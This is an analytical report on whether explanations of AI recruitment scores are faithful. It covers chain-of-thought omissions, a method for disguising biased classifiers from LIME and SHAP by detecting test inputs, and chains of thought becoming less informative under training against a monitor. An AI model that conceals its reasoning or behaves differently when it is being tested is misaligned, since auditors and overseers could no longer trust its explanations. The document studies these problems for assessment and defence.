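A provider can't take a rate from these studies and put it on a label beside the score. DeepSeek-R1's acknowledgement rate nearly doubled from one hint test to another, and changing only the judge's definition moved Qwen3.5-27B's rate by 30 percentage points. Mayne and colleagues' rate of misleading explanations can't be used instead, because it concerns predictions rather than causes. Many of the tested models also have newer versions, which may be better or worse.

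Knowing which kinds of hint models fail to mention is more useful to a provider, because applicants' files contain similar information. A hiring manager's comment resembles the professor's opinion, and a database field marked "previously rejected" resembles the hidden tag. A score from an earlier application resembles the model's supposed earlier answer, which the models in Young's hint study were least likely to acknowledge. The provider could avoid this risk by removing old scores and comments before the model reads the file.

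The step-removal results are less relevant to recruitment, because the model can always go back to the CV. The example of adding 36 and 59 is a better warning, particularly for explanations that a model writes after the score. It shows that a model can produce the right result and describe a standard method that it did not use.

The hiring experiments come closest to our recruitment system, but their models decided whether to interview someone instead of giving scores out of 100. Arcuschin and colleagues used only one job description, for a software engineer. None of the main results concerns career breaks, and a model that favours women's names could still penalise parental leave. The direction of a bias may also change with the model, the job or the instructions, so a provider should not assume that its system favours women.

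These experiments show that a protected characteristic can affect a model's hiring decision even when the model gives only ordinary professional reasons. The effects that Arcuschin and colleagues found in hiring were mostly 3 to 5 percentage points. With an effect of that size, if 400 applicants all had one version of the characteristic instead of the other, the number of interviews would change by 12 to 20. A recruiter could read all 400 explanations, find every one reasonable, and still not know which decisions the characteristic had changed.

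## Whether outside explanation tools do better and whether faithfulness can be tested

A provider that distrusts a model's own reasons can get explanations from separate software. Separate software is the only option for many high-risk systems, because they are classifiers, which turn a table of facts about a person into a score or a yes-or-no answer and write no text. The best-known tools are LIME, SHAP and programs that search for counterfactuals. They run the model on altered inputs and record how its output changes, so their explanations at least depend on what the model does.

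### How LIME, SHAP and counterfactual tools work

LIME imitates the model in the neighbourhood of one applicant. It makes many altered copies of the applicant's data, runs the model on each, and fits a simple formula to the results, giving more weight to the copies closest to the original. The formula multiplies each feature by a number and adds up the products. Those numbers are the explanation. Slack, Hilgard and colleagues (2019), in *Fooling LIME and SHAP*, describe this as a search for the formula $g$ that makes the following quantity as small as possible:

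$$\sum_{x'} \pi_x(x')\,[f(x') - g(x')]^2 + \Omega(g)$$

Here $f$ is the model, $x'$ is an altered copy, $\pi_x(x')$ is the weight of that copy, and $\Omega(g)$ is a penalty for using many features.

SHAP starts from the difference between the applicant's score and a reference score, and divides it among the features. Suppose a scoring program considers only whether an applicant has a degree and relevant experience. It gives 40 points to someone with neither, 50 for the degree alone, 46 for experience alone and 62 for both. For an applicant with both, SHAP has 22 points to divide. It adds the features one at a time, in every possible order, and averages what each one contributes:

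| Order | Degree adds | Experience adds |
|---|---|---|
| Degree first | 10 | 12 |
| Experience first | 16 | 6 |
| Average | 13 | 9 |

The explanation is therefore 40 + 13 + 9 = 62. Ten features can be ordered in more than 3.6 million ways, so software often estimates the averages from a sample.

The answer also depends on the reference. Compared with someone who has a degree but no experience, and so scores 50, the same applicant gets nothing for the degree and 12 points for experience, and this calculation is as correct as the other one.

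A counterfactual tool searches for a small change to the input that would alter the decision. If the tool has run the model on the changed input, its statement about that change is true. But there may be many such changes, and the tool needs a rule for choosing the smallest. For our applicant with a score of 62 and an interview threshold of 65, one counterfactual might remove the career break and another add a master's degree. Both could be true, but only the one about the career break would alert the recruiter to the unlawful deduction.

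### Models built to fool the tools

The altered copies that LIME and SHAP create often look unlike real people. A copy might combine an age of 23 with 30 years of experience. Slack and colleagues realised that a dishonest developer could train a program to recognise such copies and then treat them differently:

$$e(x) = \begin{cases} \text{biased decision}, & \text{if } x \text{ looks like a real person} \\ \text{harmless decision}, & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

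They built biased models that relied only on race or gender, disguised them in this way, and used LIME and SHAP to explain the results. In the main version of the test, the harmless decisions depended on a single innocuous feature.

| Data | LIME ranked the innocent feature first | SHAP no longer ranked race or gender first | Decisions the SHAP disguise left unchanged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reoffending (COMPAS) | 100% | 84% | 91% |
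| Violent crime by community | 100% | 100% | 75% |
| German credit | 91% | 85% | 80% |

SHAP was harder to fool than LIME. Hiding the bias from LIME changed none of the biased decisions, but hiding it from SHAP changed up to a quarter of them. When the harmless decisions depended on two innocent features, SHAP still ranked race first for about 30% of cases in the two datasets where the researchers tested this.

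The experiment shows that an auditor can't accept an attribution that shows no reliance on race as proof that a model ignores race. It doesn't show that ordinary attributions are wrong, because an honest provider has no reason to build such a disguise. Running both LIME and SHAP would help, because the models built to fool LIME did not fool SHAP. *SHLIME* (2025) proposes a defence against this kind of attack. An auditor could also test the model on pairs of realistic CVs that differ only in the career break, since the disguise works only when the model can distinguish test inputs from real ones.

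### What happens when honest tools disagree

Krishna, Han and colleagues interviewed 25 data scientists at American technology and financial companies for *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (2022). Of these, 22 almost always used several explanation tools on the same prediction, and 21 had often found that the tools disagreed. One interviewee described a loan refusal where bankruptcy favoured refusal according to one tool and approval according to another.

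The researchers then compared six tools, including LIME and a version of SHAP, on tables, news articles and images. One of their measures is the share of top features that two explanations have in common:

$$\text{feature agreement} = \frac{\text{number of features in both top-}k\text{ lists}}{k}$$

Comparing only the top features can overstate agreement. On the reoffending data, the study compared the top five of only seven features, so any two lists had to share at least three. For 10 of the 15 pairs of tools, the full rankings sometimes ran in opposite directions. The tools disagreed more on credit data with 20 features, and more still on text. For news articles, most pairs of tools put fewer than one in ten of the top words in the same position. However, LIME and SHAP agreed closely on images when both worked with large patches instead of single pixels.

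Krishna and colleagues also showed pairs of conflicting explanations to about two dozen researchers and data scientists and asked which they would rely on. In 86% of responses, people either used an arbitrary rule, such as picking their favourite tool, or didn't know what to do. If specialists choose this way, a provider can't reasonably leave the choice to a recruiter.

LIME and SHAP can give different numbers for the same decision without either being wrong, because they measure different things. LIME estimates how the score changes near this applicant, while SHAP gives each input a share of the difference between the applicant's score and a reference score. Most users never learn this, and the tools' coloured bars look the same.

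*Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) proposes training models so that explanation tools agree more about them, with developers controlling how much. This would spare users some confusion, but two tools can agree and still both mislead.

Some instability will remain whatever the tool. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) gives a computer-checked proof that no ranking of features can be faithful, stable and complete at once when features are strongly correlated. Years of employment and years since graduation are a likely example. Two equally accurate recruitment models could each rely on a different one, so a faithful ranking would have to change when the provider replaced one model with the other. The paper includes a template for disclosing such instability to regulators.

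### Why an attribution may not predict the effect of a change

A recruiter who sees that experience contributed +12 will probably infer that more experience would raise the score. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves that this inference can be no better than a guess. The result covers SHAP and every other method that satisfies completeness and linearity. Completeness here means that the attributions add up to the difference between this score and the average score. Linearity means that if a model adds up a separate effect for each feature, each feature's attribution depends only on that feature's effect.

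Completeness alone is enough to see the problem. Take two programs that use only years of experience, both with an average score of 58:

- One gives our applicant 58, so the attribution for experience must be zero, yet another year would raise the score to 66.
- The other gives 70 to everyone with three to ten years. The attribution is +12, yet another year would change nothing for someone with five.

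The theorem concerns a user who looks only at the attribution and has to decide between two possibilities, such as whether the score rises or falls with experience. If the model could be any of a wide range of models, as neural networks can, then:

$$\text{sensitivity} + \text{specificity} \le 1$$

These are the rates the user can count on whichever model it turns out to be. Tossing a coin gives exactly 1.

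Bilodeau and colleagues also tested whether the problem in their worst-case theorem arises in ordinary cases. For one family of simple curves, the attribution had the wrong sign at least a quarter of the time. They also trained neural networks on real data and moved each feature by up to 10% of its range. SHAP was close to guessing when predicting whether an increase would raise the output. LIME and some simpler methods could do better on tabular data, but on images every method was about as good as guessing.

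The result has limits. Attributions are reliable for models that only multiply and add, and SHAP's numbers still correctly divide the difference from the reference, but it is a mistake to read them as forecasts. Bilodeau and colleagues recommend deciding exactly what to find out, then running the model repeatedly to find it. For our applicant, one extra run without the career break gives 78, which answers the recruiter's question better than any attribution could.

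### Explanations from a party with an interest

*Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts* (Bordt, Finck and colleagues, 2022) distinguishes between cases where the giver and the recipient of an explanation want the same thing from it and cases where they don't. A company that builds a tool for detecting skin cancer wants doctors to use it well, so the company has good reason to give them helpful explanations. A bank that refuses a loan has reason to give the customer an explanation that is hard to challenge.

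A bank can pick the explanation that looks better without lying, because it chooses the tool, the tool's settings and the reference group, and also controls the precise shape of the model. When Bordt and colleagues applied four tools to one person's record and one income model, SHAP gave great weight to the first of 12 features, whereas a method based on the counterfactual program DiCE gave most weight to the ninth.

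In a recruitment system, the interests of the provider and the recruiter only partly align. Bordt and colleagues treat a system's developer and user as one party because their interests usually align. A recruiter who spots a malfunction helps the provider improve its product, but the provider also benefits if recruiters find nothing wrong, and it wants its evidence to satisfy the authorities. If the employer passes the explanation on to a rejected applicant, the employer's and applicant's interests are plainly opposed.

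Bordt and colleagues go further and argue that a complicated model generally has no single true reason for a decision for a tool to discover. This is convincing for attributions, since there are several reasonable ways to divide 22 points between a degree and experience. It is less convincing for the effect of a specified change, because removing the career break either raises the score from 62 to 78 or doesn't, and the provider can't alter that by choosing a different tool. Their own view of testing supports this, since they say examiners can at best check whether an explanation is consistent with the decision, and would often do better to test the decisions directly. Bordt and colleagues would forbid opaque models in favour of interpretable ones where society is unwilling to give the operator any discretion.

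### Scoring the tools against the AI Act

In *Assessing Model-Agnostic XAI Methods against EU AI Act Explainability Requirements*, Sovrano, Vilone and Lognoul (2026) are more hopeful about these tools. They rated ten tools from 1 to 5 on properties such as whether an explanation names only features that mattered, whether it misses any, and whether it stays stable under small changes. They then weighted each property by how strongly they thought each part of the Act requires it.

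For Articles 13 and 14 together, SHAP scored highest, with 0.84 out of 1, the average of its scores for faithfulness (0.88) and robustness (0.80). A method that turns SHAP values into rules came next with 0.70. LIME would get 0.30 by the same formula, because its explanations vary between runs and are easy to manipulate.

The ranking is a useful summary of the literature and is consistent with Slack and colleagues' finding that LIME is more vulnerable, but it is weak evidence that SHAP satisfies the Act. ChatGPT produced the initial ratings, and Sovrano and colleagues then revised every one in light of published work. They gave SHAP full marks for naming all and only the features that matter, which is hard to reconcile with Bilodeau and colleagues' results if "matter" means that changing the feature changes the output. They tested whether the ranking held under different legal weights, but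 not under different ratings. They also write that the scores are not proof of compliance.

### Three measures that give different verdicts

Instead of choosing a tool by reputation, a provider could measure how faithful its explanations are. Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, examine why the available measures disagree. Three common ones are:

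- Infidelity, for attributions. The tester alters the input, uses the attributions to predict the change in score, and averages the squared errors. Lower is better.
- Sufficiency, for explanations that name certain features. The tester keeps only those features and records how far the score falls. Lower is better.
- Comprehensiveness, also for named features. The tester removes those features and records how far the score falls. Higher is better.

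Suppose a model gives a score of 0.9 to anyone with experience or a degree, and 0.1 to everyone else. An applicant has both, and the explanation for their score is "experience".

| Explanation | Sufficiency score | Comprehensiveness score |
|---|---|---|
| Experience | 0.9 − 0.9 = 0 | 0.9 − 0.9 = 0 |
| Experience and degree | 0.9 − 0.9 = 0 | 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8 |

The explanation "experience" gets the best possible sufficiency score, because experience alone is enough for the model to output 0.9. It fails completely on comprehensiveness, because the degree keeps the output at 0.9 when experience is removed. A provider and a critic could therefore truthfully report opposite results for the same explanation by choosing different measures.

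Infidelity doesn't settle the matter, because it depends on which alterations the tester makes. SHAP would give experience and the degree 0.4 each. Compare this with an attribution that gives both of them zero:

| Alterations | Infidelity of 0.4 and 0.4 | Infidelity of 0 and 0 |
|---|---|---|
| Remove one feature at a time | 0.16 | 0 |
| Remove either feature or both, equally often | 0.11 | 0.21 |

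If the tester removes only one of the two features at a time, the claim that neither contributed anything appears perfectly faithful. Also testing with both features removed reverses the ranking of the explanations.

Shanklin and colleagues describe every such measure as a set of three choices: which altered inputs to run the model on (the comparisons), what counts in the explanation's favour (the assessment), and how to combine the results into one number (the aggregation).

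| Measure | Comparisons | Assessment | Aggregation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Infidelity | Inputs with chosen alterations | Attributions predict the change in score | Average |
| Sufficiency | The input with only the named features | The score stays high | Average (of one result) |
| Comprehensiveness | The input without the named features | The score falls | Average (of one result) |

They fit eight published measures into this scheme and conclude that the measures disagree because "faithful" is an incomplete requirement. An explanation can be accurate only about something specific, and the word "experience" doesn't specify whether experience was enough for the score or necessary for it. Which of these the explanation should claim depends on its purpose.

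This seems right, and it suggests a remedy that doesn't need a better measure. The provider can write the claim out in full: "Either experience or a degree would have been enough, and losing one of them would not have changed the score." A tester can then check each half separately. The scheme covers only attributions and lists of features, so applying it to a paragraph of reasons requires first breaking the paragraph into definite claims.

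### The reasons American lenders have to give

Shanklin and colleagues test their approach on a law that is more definite than Article 14. Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and its implementing rule, Regulation B, an American lender that refuses credit must send an adverse action notice with the "principal reasons". According to the official interpretation, these reasons must "accurately describe the factors actually considered or scored". The lender may not leave out a principal reason, but it doesn't have to explain how or why a factor counted against the applicant. Congress wanted the notices to discourage discrimination and to help people correct errors or improve their next application.

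Researchers at the bank Wells Fargo proposed a way to produce such notices from a complex model. Their method, a form of SHAP, compares the refused applicant with an approved reference profile, divides the difference in predicted risk among factors such as credit history, and names the factors with the largest shares. The bank later applied for a patent.

The law offers some guidance on which applicant to use as the reference. A notice explains why the lender refused an applicant rather than approving them, so the natural comparison is with someone who only just qualified. One of the regulator's examples compares applicants with people who scored at or slightly above the passing mark. The Wells Fargo method allows such a reference, although the researchers' illustration used a considerably stronger profile.

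The law is less helpful when two factors act together. Shanklin and colleagues imagine an applicant whose short credit history and heavy use of existing credit add 4 points of risk, but only in combination. (The points are log-odds, a scale on which such models add up risk.) Two other factors act independently:

| Factor | Share under the Wells Fargo method | Fall in risk if only this factor improves |
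|---|---|---|
| Short credit history | 2 | 4 |
| Heavy use of existing credit | 2 | 4 |
| Late payments | 3 | 3 |
| Recent credit inquiries | 2.5 | 2.5 |

A notice with two reasons would name late payments and inquiries. If the figure for credit use was a clerical error, the notice would not prompt the applicant to check it, even though correcting it would help more than fixing either named factor.

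Ranking the factors by the last column would fail in other cases. If a penalty applies when either of two factors is bad, and both are, improving only one doesn't remove the penalty, so neither would appear as a reason. Shanklin and colleagues leave the question open. A legal duty to give the true principal reasons therefore rules out invented ones and narrows the choice of reference, but it doesn't determine which formula to use. Article 14(4)(c) doesn't mention reasons, so an assessor in Europe has less guidance.

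### Who grades the text

Written explanations are also hard to test because someone has to judge what the text admits. In Young's hint study, the acknowledgement rate was 69.7% with Claude Sonnet 4 as the grader and 82.6% with a phrase search backed by a panel of models. *Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure* (Young, 2026) reports 74.4% for the phrase search alone on the same chains of thought. The cruder keyword search that Young ran on nearly the same data implies about 88%.

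A larger sample wouldn't make these figures agree. The 95% confidence interval is 81.9% to 83.3% for the search with the panel and 68.8% to 70.6% for Claude. The two methods measure different things, each precisely, so a provider that reported only the usual margin of error would badly understate the uncertainty.

The panel method and Claude agreed least on the hint about a professor's opinion, giving the same verdict in 56.5% of cases. Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was only 0.06. The panel method accepted a chain that Claude rejected in 883 cases, and the reverse happened in only 2. The graders differed mainly over whether a mention of the professor was enough. For the hint about an automated grader, kappa was 0.42.

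Young recommends that researchers publish the grader's full instructions, use at least two graders, report the range of results, and avoid comparing figures from studies with different graders. This is affordable, since Claude's verdicts on all 10,276 cases cost $48.99. But no humans graded the chains, so nobody knows which method comes closest to a careful human reader. The graders also judged only the text, so their verdicts can't establish whether the model relied on what it mentioned.

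In the original hint study, Young used Claude's lower rates as the main result, partly out of caution. A provider seeking approval for its product would be tempted to publish the higher rates.

### What an assessor could ask for

No existing measure can support a certificate that a system's explanations are faithful in general. An assessor, such as an auditor or a public authority, can still ask the provider to show how often particular claims are true. For the recruitment system, a defensible request would cover:

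- the exact claim each explanation makes, for example "with a typical amount of project experience, this applicant would have scored at least 3 points more";
- the tool, reference profile and settings, which the provider must fix before it sees the results;
- the changes it made to the CVs, including changes to several factors together;
- how much the score varies when the same CV goes through the system again;
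- the share of claims that proved true, overall and for relevant groups;
- for written reasons, the results from at least two graders, their full instructions, and a sample that people have checked;
- the effect of a fixed list of changes, such as removing a career break, whether or not the explanation mentions them.

Reporting results by group is as necessary for explanations as it is for scores. If 300 of 400 claims are true, but only 20 of the 50 about applicants with career breaks are, the share of true claims is 75% overall and 40% for that group.

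The fixed list is meant to catch omissions, which tests of the stated claims would not reveal. The provider should report every large effect that the explanations left out.

The assessor should also choose some of the applicants and changes, and test them on the version of the system that employers use. This makes it harder for a provider to tune its explanations to the test or disguise the model. With 400 applications, ten changed versions of each, and three runs of every original and changed CV, the test takes 13,200 runs. That is manageable for a product that already processes several hundred applications for a single job.

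## Whether models can be made to give true reasons

A provider that tests its system's written reasons and finds many of them false can stop showing them or try to make them truer. Whether it can realistically make them truer depends on why models misstate their reasons. One view blames a defect in training. Developers reward models for good answers and readable text, but little in ordinary training penalises false reasons. On this view, developers could add such a penalty.

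The opposing view is that the problem will last, because more capable models do more of their reasoning without writing it down. Pachocki and colleagues at OpenAI (2026), in *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?*, expect chains of thought to become less useful for monitoring as models scale, although they call their measures imperfect. Lindsey (2026) reports in *Interpretability team priorities update* that Anthropic found Claude Mythos 5.2 to be much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. A chain of thought may then leave out more of what produced the answer, even if everything in it is true. A short paragraph could still give the main cause of a score, if the model can identify it.

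### Rewarding a match between reasons and behaviour

Pres, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, treat the problem as a defect and propose training models for self-consistency. Ordinary training judges each response separately. A score of 62 with a sensible paragraph about project experience looks fine by itself, and the fault appears only when someone compares it with the response to a changed CV. Applied to recruitment, the proposed training would work like this:

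1. The model reads an application, writes its reasons and gives a score.
2. A program changes whatever the reasons called decisive, for instance by adding two projects.
3. The model scores the changed application.
4. Training rewards the model if the new score fits the stated reasons.

In the simplest version, a consistency measure $\phi$ is 0 when the score fits and −1 when it doesn't. Training then looks for the model settings $\theta$ that maximise:

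$$L(\theta) + \lambda\,\mathbb{E}[\phi]$$

Here $L$ is the ordinary training objective, $\mathbb{E}[\phi]$ is the average consistency, and $\lambda$ sets how much consistency counts.

Adding two projects leaves our applicant's score at 62, so $\phi$ is −1. Training could correct this by changing the paragraph or by making the model give more weight to projects. Pres and colleagues see uses for both. An employer might prefer the second because it wants to score people on their experience. But the model could learn to reward projects and still deduct 16 points for parental leave. The program changes only what the reasons mention, so to detect that deduction it would also have to vary things they leave out.

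Pres and colleagues acknowledge other risks in the proposal. A model could avoid contradicting itself by becoming uselessly cautious, such as by writing that "many factors contributed" to every score. Keeping the ordinary objective in the formula is meant to prevent this. Consistency training may also make a model worse at tasks that need flexibility, and in one set of experiments it increased sycophancy, the tendency to agree with the user.

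### What training has achieved so far

Developers can't train a model on true explanations because nobody has a collection of them. *Investigating Training and Generalization in Faithful Self-Explanations of Large Language Models* (2025) instead uses "pseudo-faithful" explanations, which are built around a word that influenced the model's answer.

Hase and Potts (2026), in *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness*, use the model's own behaviour instead. As in the hint tests, they add a cue to a question and record the model's chain of thought and answer. A second model reads these and predicts what the first would answer without the cue. If the prediction is wrong, the first model rewrites its chain to state the cue's influence until the prediction is right, up to a limit of ten attempts. Training then favours the rewritten chain over the original.

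They measure success with a score that is high only if the second model recognises when a cue changed the answer and also when it didn't:

$$\sqrt{\text{share of influenced answers caught} \times \text{share of other answers correctly cleared}}$$

The training raised this score by 35 points for OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b. On a set of logic problems, the share of influenced answers that were caught rose from 12% to 87%, with false alarms below 3%.

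In one example, a woman asks whether it was wrong to eat her husband's doughnut and adds that she thinks it wasn't. Before training, the model agreed with her, and its reasoning did not mention deferring to her opinion. After training, it wrote that eating the doughnut was inconsiderate, that it would adjust its answer to her view, and that the answer was therefore no. The model was still sycophantic, but a reader could now see this in its reasoning. A recruitment model trained this way might still lower a candidate's score for parental leave but disclose that it had done so, leaving the recruiter to reverse the deduction.

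Whether the improvement carries over depends on the new case. Training on one set of questions improved a smaller OpenAI model's score by 28 to 47 points on three others. Results for Qwen3-235B varied with the type of cue:

| Type of cue | Score before training | Score after training |
|---|---|---|
| Kinds of cue left out of training | 35% | 70% |
| Cues in favour of an answer | 34% | 72% |
| Cues against an answer | 53% | 57% |

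A note saying "do not interview" is closer to the last type. A career break is not a planted cue, so a more relevant experiment may be the one in which Hase and Potts made general changes to questions, such as replacing "most" with "least". Separate training for these changes improved predictions by only about 2 percentage points, and on two of the four datasets the gain came from changes in the model's answers rather than from better reasoning. Training on cues did not improve results for these changes.

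Cheah, Siegel and colleagues (2026), in *Training Large Language Models for Self-Explanation Faithfulness*, reward a model for mentioning an inserted word or opinion if, and only if, it changed the decision. They measure the correlation between influence and mention. If each occurs in half of the cases, the correlation is related to the share of cases the explanation gets right:

$$\text{correlation} = 2 \times \text{share right} - 1$$

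Before training, two models with 8 billion parameters had correlations near zero, which is no better than guessing. Training raised the correlations to 0.664 and 0.607 for inserted opinions, or about 83% and 80% right, and to 0.536 and 0.404 for inserted random words. The improvement carried over to new sets of questions but hardly at all from one kind of insertion to another. The best result across kinds was 0.178, or about 59% right, when a model trained on random words had to disclose the influence of opinions.

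These figures may be too favourable. Cheah and colleagues identified which insertions affected the model's decisions before training and did not update the list as the model changed, so some of the gain may come from decisions shifting to fit the old list. They also report the same two figures, 0.664 and 0.607, for a simpler test in which models only had to say whether an opinion had changed their decision, so one pair may be a copying error. Models trained for the simpler test still failed to disclose the influence when they wrote explanations, so being able to detect an influence on request is evidently not enough to make a model report it.

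By December 2027, a provider that can retrain its model could plausibly use pairs of CVs to teach it to disclose particular influences. This need not be expensive, since Hase and Potts ran a small version of their experiment for about $6.25. But a provider that discovers a deduction for parental leave should remove the deduction rather than train the model to disclose it. Disclosure would be most valuable for influences that nobody has thought to test, but the evidence that training works is weakest for those influences.

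### Rewarding reasons that look good

Some training could make explanations worse by making them more plausible without making them more faithful. Suppose the software company asks recruiters to rate each paragraph and trains the model on their ratings. Recruiters may give "limited project experience" a high rating and "two years of parental leave, deduct 16 points" a low one. The model would learn to write the first kind of paragraph more often, while the deduction stayed in place.

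Cheah and colleagues make a similar criticism of MARIO, an earlier method that rewards reasons for leading an outside model to the correct answer. A persuasive argument for that answer can earn the reward even if it hides a bias that influenced the decision. Hase and Potts instead reward reasons that help an outside model predict what the trained model will do. A convincing but false reason should lead to a wrong prediction and lose the reward, provided the test includes a change that exposes the falsehood.

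Penalising suspicious reasoning may also teach a model to hide the reasoning and keep the behaviour. In *Monitorability Is Trainable*, Bakker and Anwar (2026) studied three models whose chains of thought had become less informative, one of them through training against a monitor. They rewarded chains that carried more information about the model's own output, without using a monitor or labelled examples, and all three models became easier to monitor. But a more informative chain could still omit a career break that influenced the score.

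A provider that retrains its model should therefore reserve some changes to CVs for testing. If recruiters' ratings rise but the paragraphs do no better on these changes, the training has probably only made them more convincing.

### What models can learn about themselves

A model can't reliably report why it gave a score unless it has some information about its own processing or can learn to predict its own behaviour. In *Looking Inward* (2024), Binder and colleagues asked models to predict their own outputs. According to Hase and Potts's summary, a model could predict its own outputs more accurately than another model could predict them.

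*Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* (Li, Guo and colleagues, 2025) tested a form of self-knowledge closer to what a recruiter needs. Qwen3-8B answered multiple-choice questions that included a hint such as "Hint: A". An explainer model then had to predict whether removing the hint would change the answer, and what the new answer would be.

| Model predicting Qwen3-8B's answers | Both parts right |
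|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, trained for the task | 83.4% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, trained for the task | 58.1% |
| Qwen3-8B, untrained | 8.9% |

The untrained model predicted a change only 8.6% of the time, although the answer changed in about half the cases. Asking an ordinary model whether the career break mattered may therefore produce a false "no".

Better self-prediction doesn't prove that a model can observe its own processing. *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language* (2025) points out that differences between the two models could also explain the improvement. Another experiment by Li and colleagues supports this caution. They trained several models to describe what patterns of activity inside Llama-3.1-8B represent. Llama-3.1-8B itself scored 76.2 out of 100, the closely related Llama-3-8B scored 77.0, and Qwen3-8B scored 70.3. Being similar to the model under study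 seems to help about as much as being that model. A provider could still use the better predictor, whatever the reason for its success.

*Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026), by Jack Lindsey, tests more directly whether models can notice something about their internal state. While a model is running, Lindsey adds a pattern of activity that represents a concept, then asks the model whether it detects an injected thought. When the concept was poetry, one model replied that it did and that the thought seemed to be about language or perhaps poetry. According to *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026), Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 succeeded about 20% of the time and almost never reported an injection when there was none.

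Later experiments suggest that models can detect more than they normally report. *Latent Introspection* (Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues, 2026) found that a Qwen model with 32 billion parameters usually denied that anything had happened, although its internal activity showed clear signs of detection. Giving the model a document beforehand that argued AI introspection is possible raised reported detection from 0.3% to 39.9%, while false alarms rose by only 0.6 percentage points. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* also cites work by Rivera and Africa in which light retraining raised detection to up to 95.5%. The retrained models named the right concept 71.2% of the time.

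The ability is unreliable, however. *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic* (2026) found evidence of introspection in open models, but the results depended heavily on the wording of the prompt. Models can also detect a disturbance and then make up what it was about. A recruitment model might similarly detect an unusual influence on a score and wrongly attribute it to project experience. Detecting an artificial disturbance is also different from identifying how ordinary processing of a CV led to a score of 62.

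By December 2027, self-reports might help a provider decide which scores to investigate. If false alarms stayed rare, a report that the career break lowered the score would justify rerunning the CV without the break. A report that the break had no influence would be much weaker evidence, because a model with a detection rate of 20% would miss 40 of 50 affected scores. Li and colleagues write that in high-stakes uses people must always check such reports with more rigorous methods.

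### Checking reasons against a model's internals

Changing the CV can show that a career break affected the score, but some influences are hard to remove from the text. A model might infer that an applicant is a woman from a combination of hobbies, schools and phrasing, so there is no single line to delete. Researchers who can see inside the model can look for the inference itself. Researchers have also used internal inspection to show that a model's explanation of how it added 36 and 59 was false.

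Recent work has focused on neurons, simple units that each add a fixed pattern to the model's developing representation of the text. Many researchers had considered neurons too confusing to interpret, because one neuron often responds to several unrelated things. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, Anthropic, November 2026) looked instead at what each neuron contributes to the output. One neuron made the same contribution, "John", for two unrelated inputs, a password-cracking program called John the Ripper and the author of the fourth Gospel. A neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the sampled cases.

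Researchers are also automating the work. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) developed a method for tracing how neurons act together to produce an output. In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) from the interpretability company Goodfire used AI agents to write descriptions of neurons in one open-weight Qwen model. Given a neuron's description, another model could tell with 95% accuracy whether a passage would activate that neuron, though using random text as the comparison made the task easier.

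With tools like these, an investigator could look for neurons connected with parental leave that were active when our applicant got 62, switch them off and run the model again. If the score rose to 78, and switching off unrelated neurons did not raise it, this would be good evidence that the model's representation of leave had lowered the score. An unchanged score would be weaker evidence that leave had no effect. Shone and Dunlap found that it usually takes changes to many neurons to make a model get a fact wrong, so the investigator might have missed some that mattered. It is therefore easier to confirm one cause by inspection than to show that a paragraph lists them all.

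A complete account of one score would also be enormous. Tigges and colleagues could switch off the weakest 92.2% of the neuron activity they studied with only a modest loss of performance. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) reports that this left 320 neurons in each layer for each token, or piece of text. A CV of 1,000 tokens would still involve 320,000 neuron activations per layer. The same post reports that, across 23 open models tested, larger models need more neurons but a smaller share of their total. The largest Gemma 3 model needed about twenty times as many per token as the smallest.

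A provider can produce the descriptions of neurons once and reuse them for many applicants, but investigating a single score still takes specialist work. That would be hard to justify for all 400 applicants when rerunning the system with a changed CV takes much less work. It makes more sense for disputed decisions, or for a sample in which reruns show an effect that nobody can explain.

Anthropic's interpretability team has moved away from trying to understand models completely. Lindsey explains that it now concentrates on nearer-term safety work, including investigating why a model acted as it did. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) reports that neurons helped an auditor find hidden behaviours in retrained models, but were usually worse at detecting harmful text than classifiers trained on labelled examples.

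By December 2027, a provider that uses an open-weight model could realistically hire specialists to investigate selected scores in this way. If the model is closed, the provider would need the firm that built it to do the work or grant access to the model's internals.
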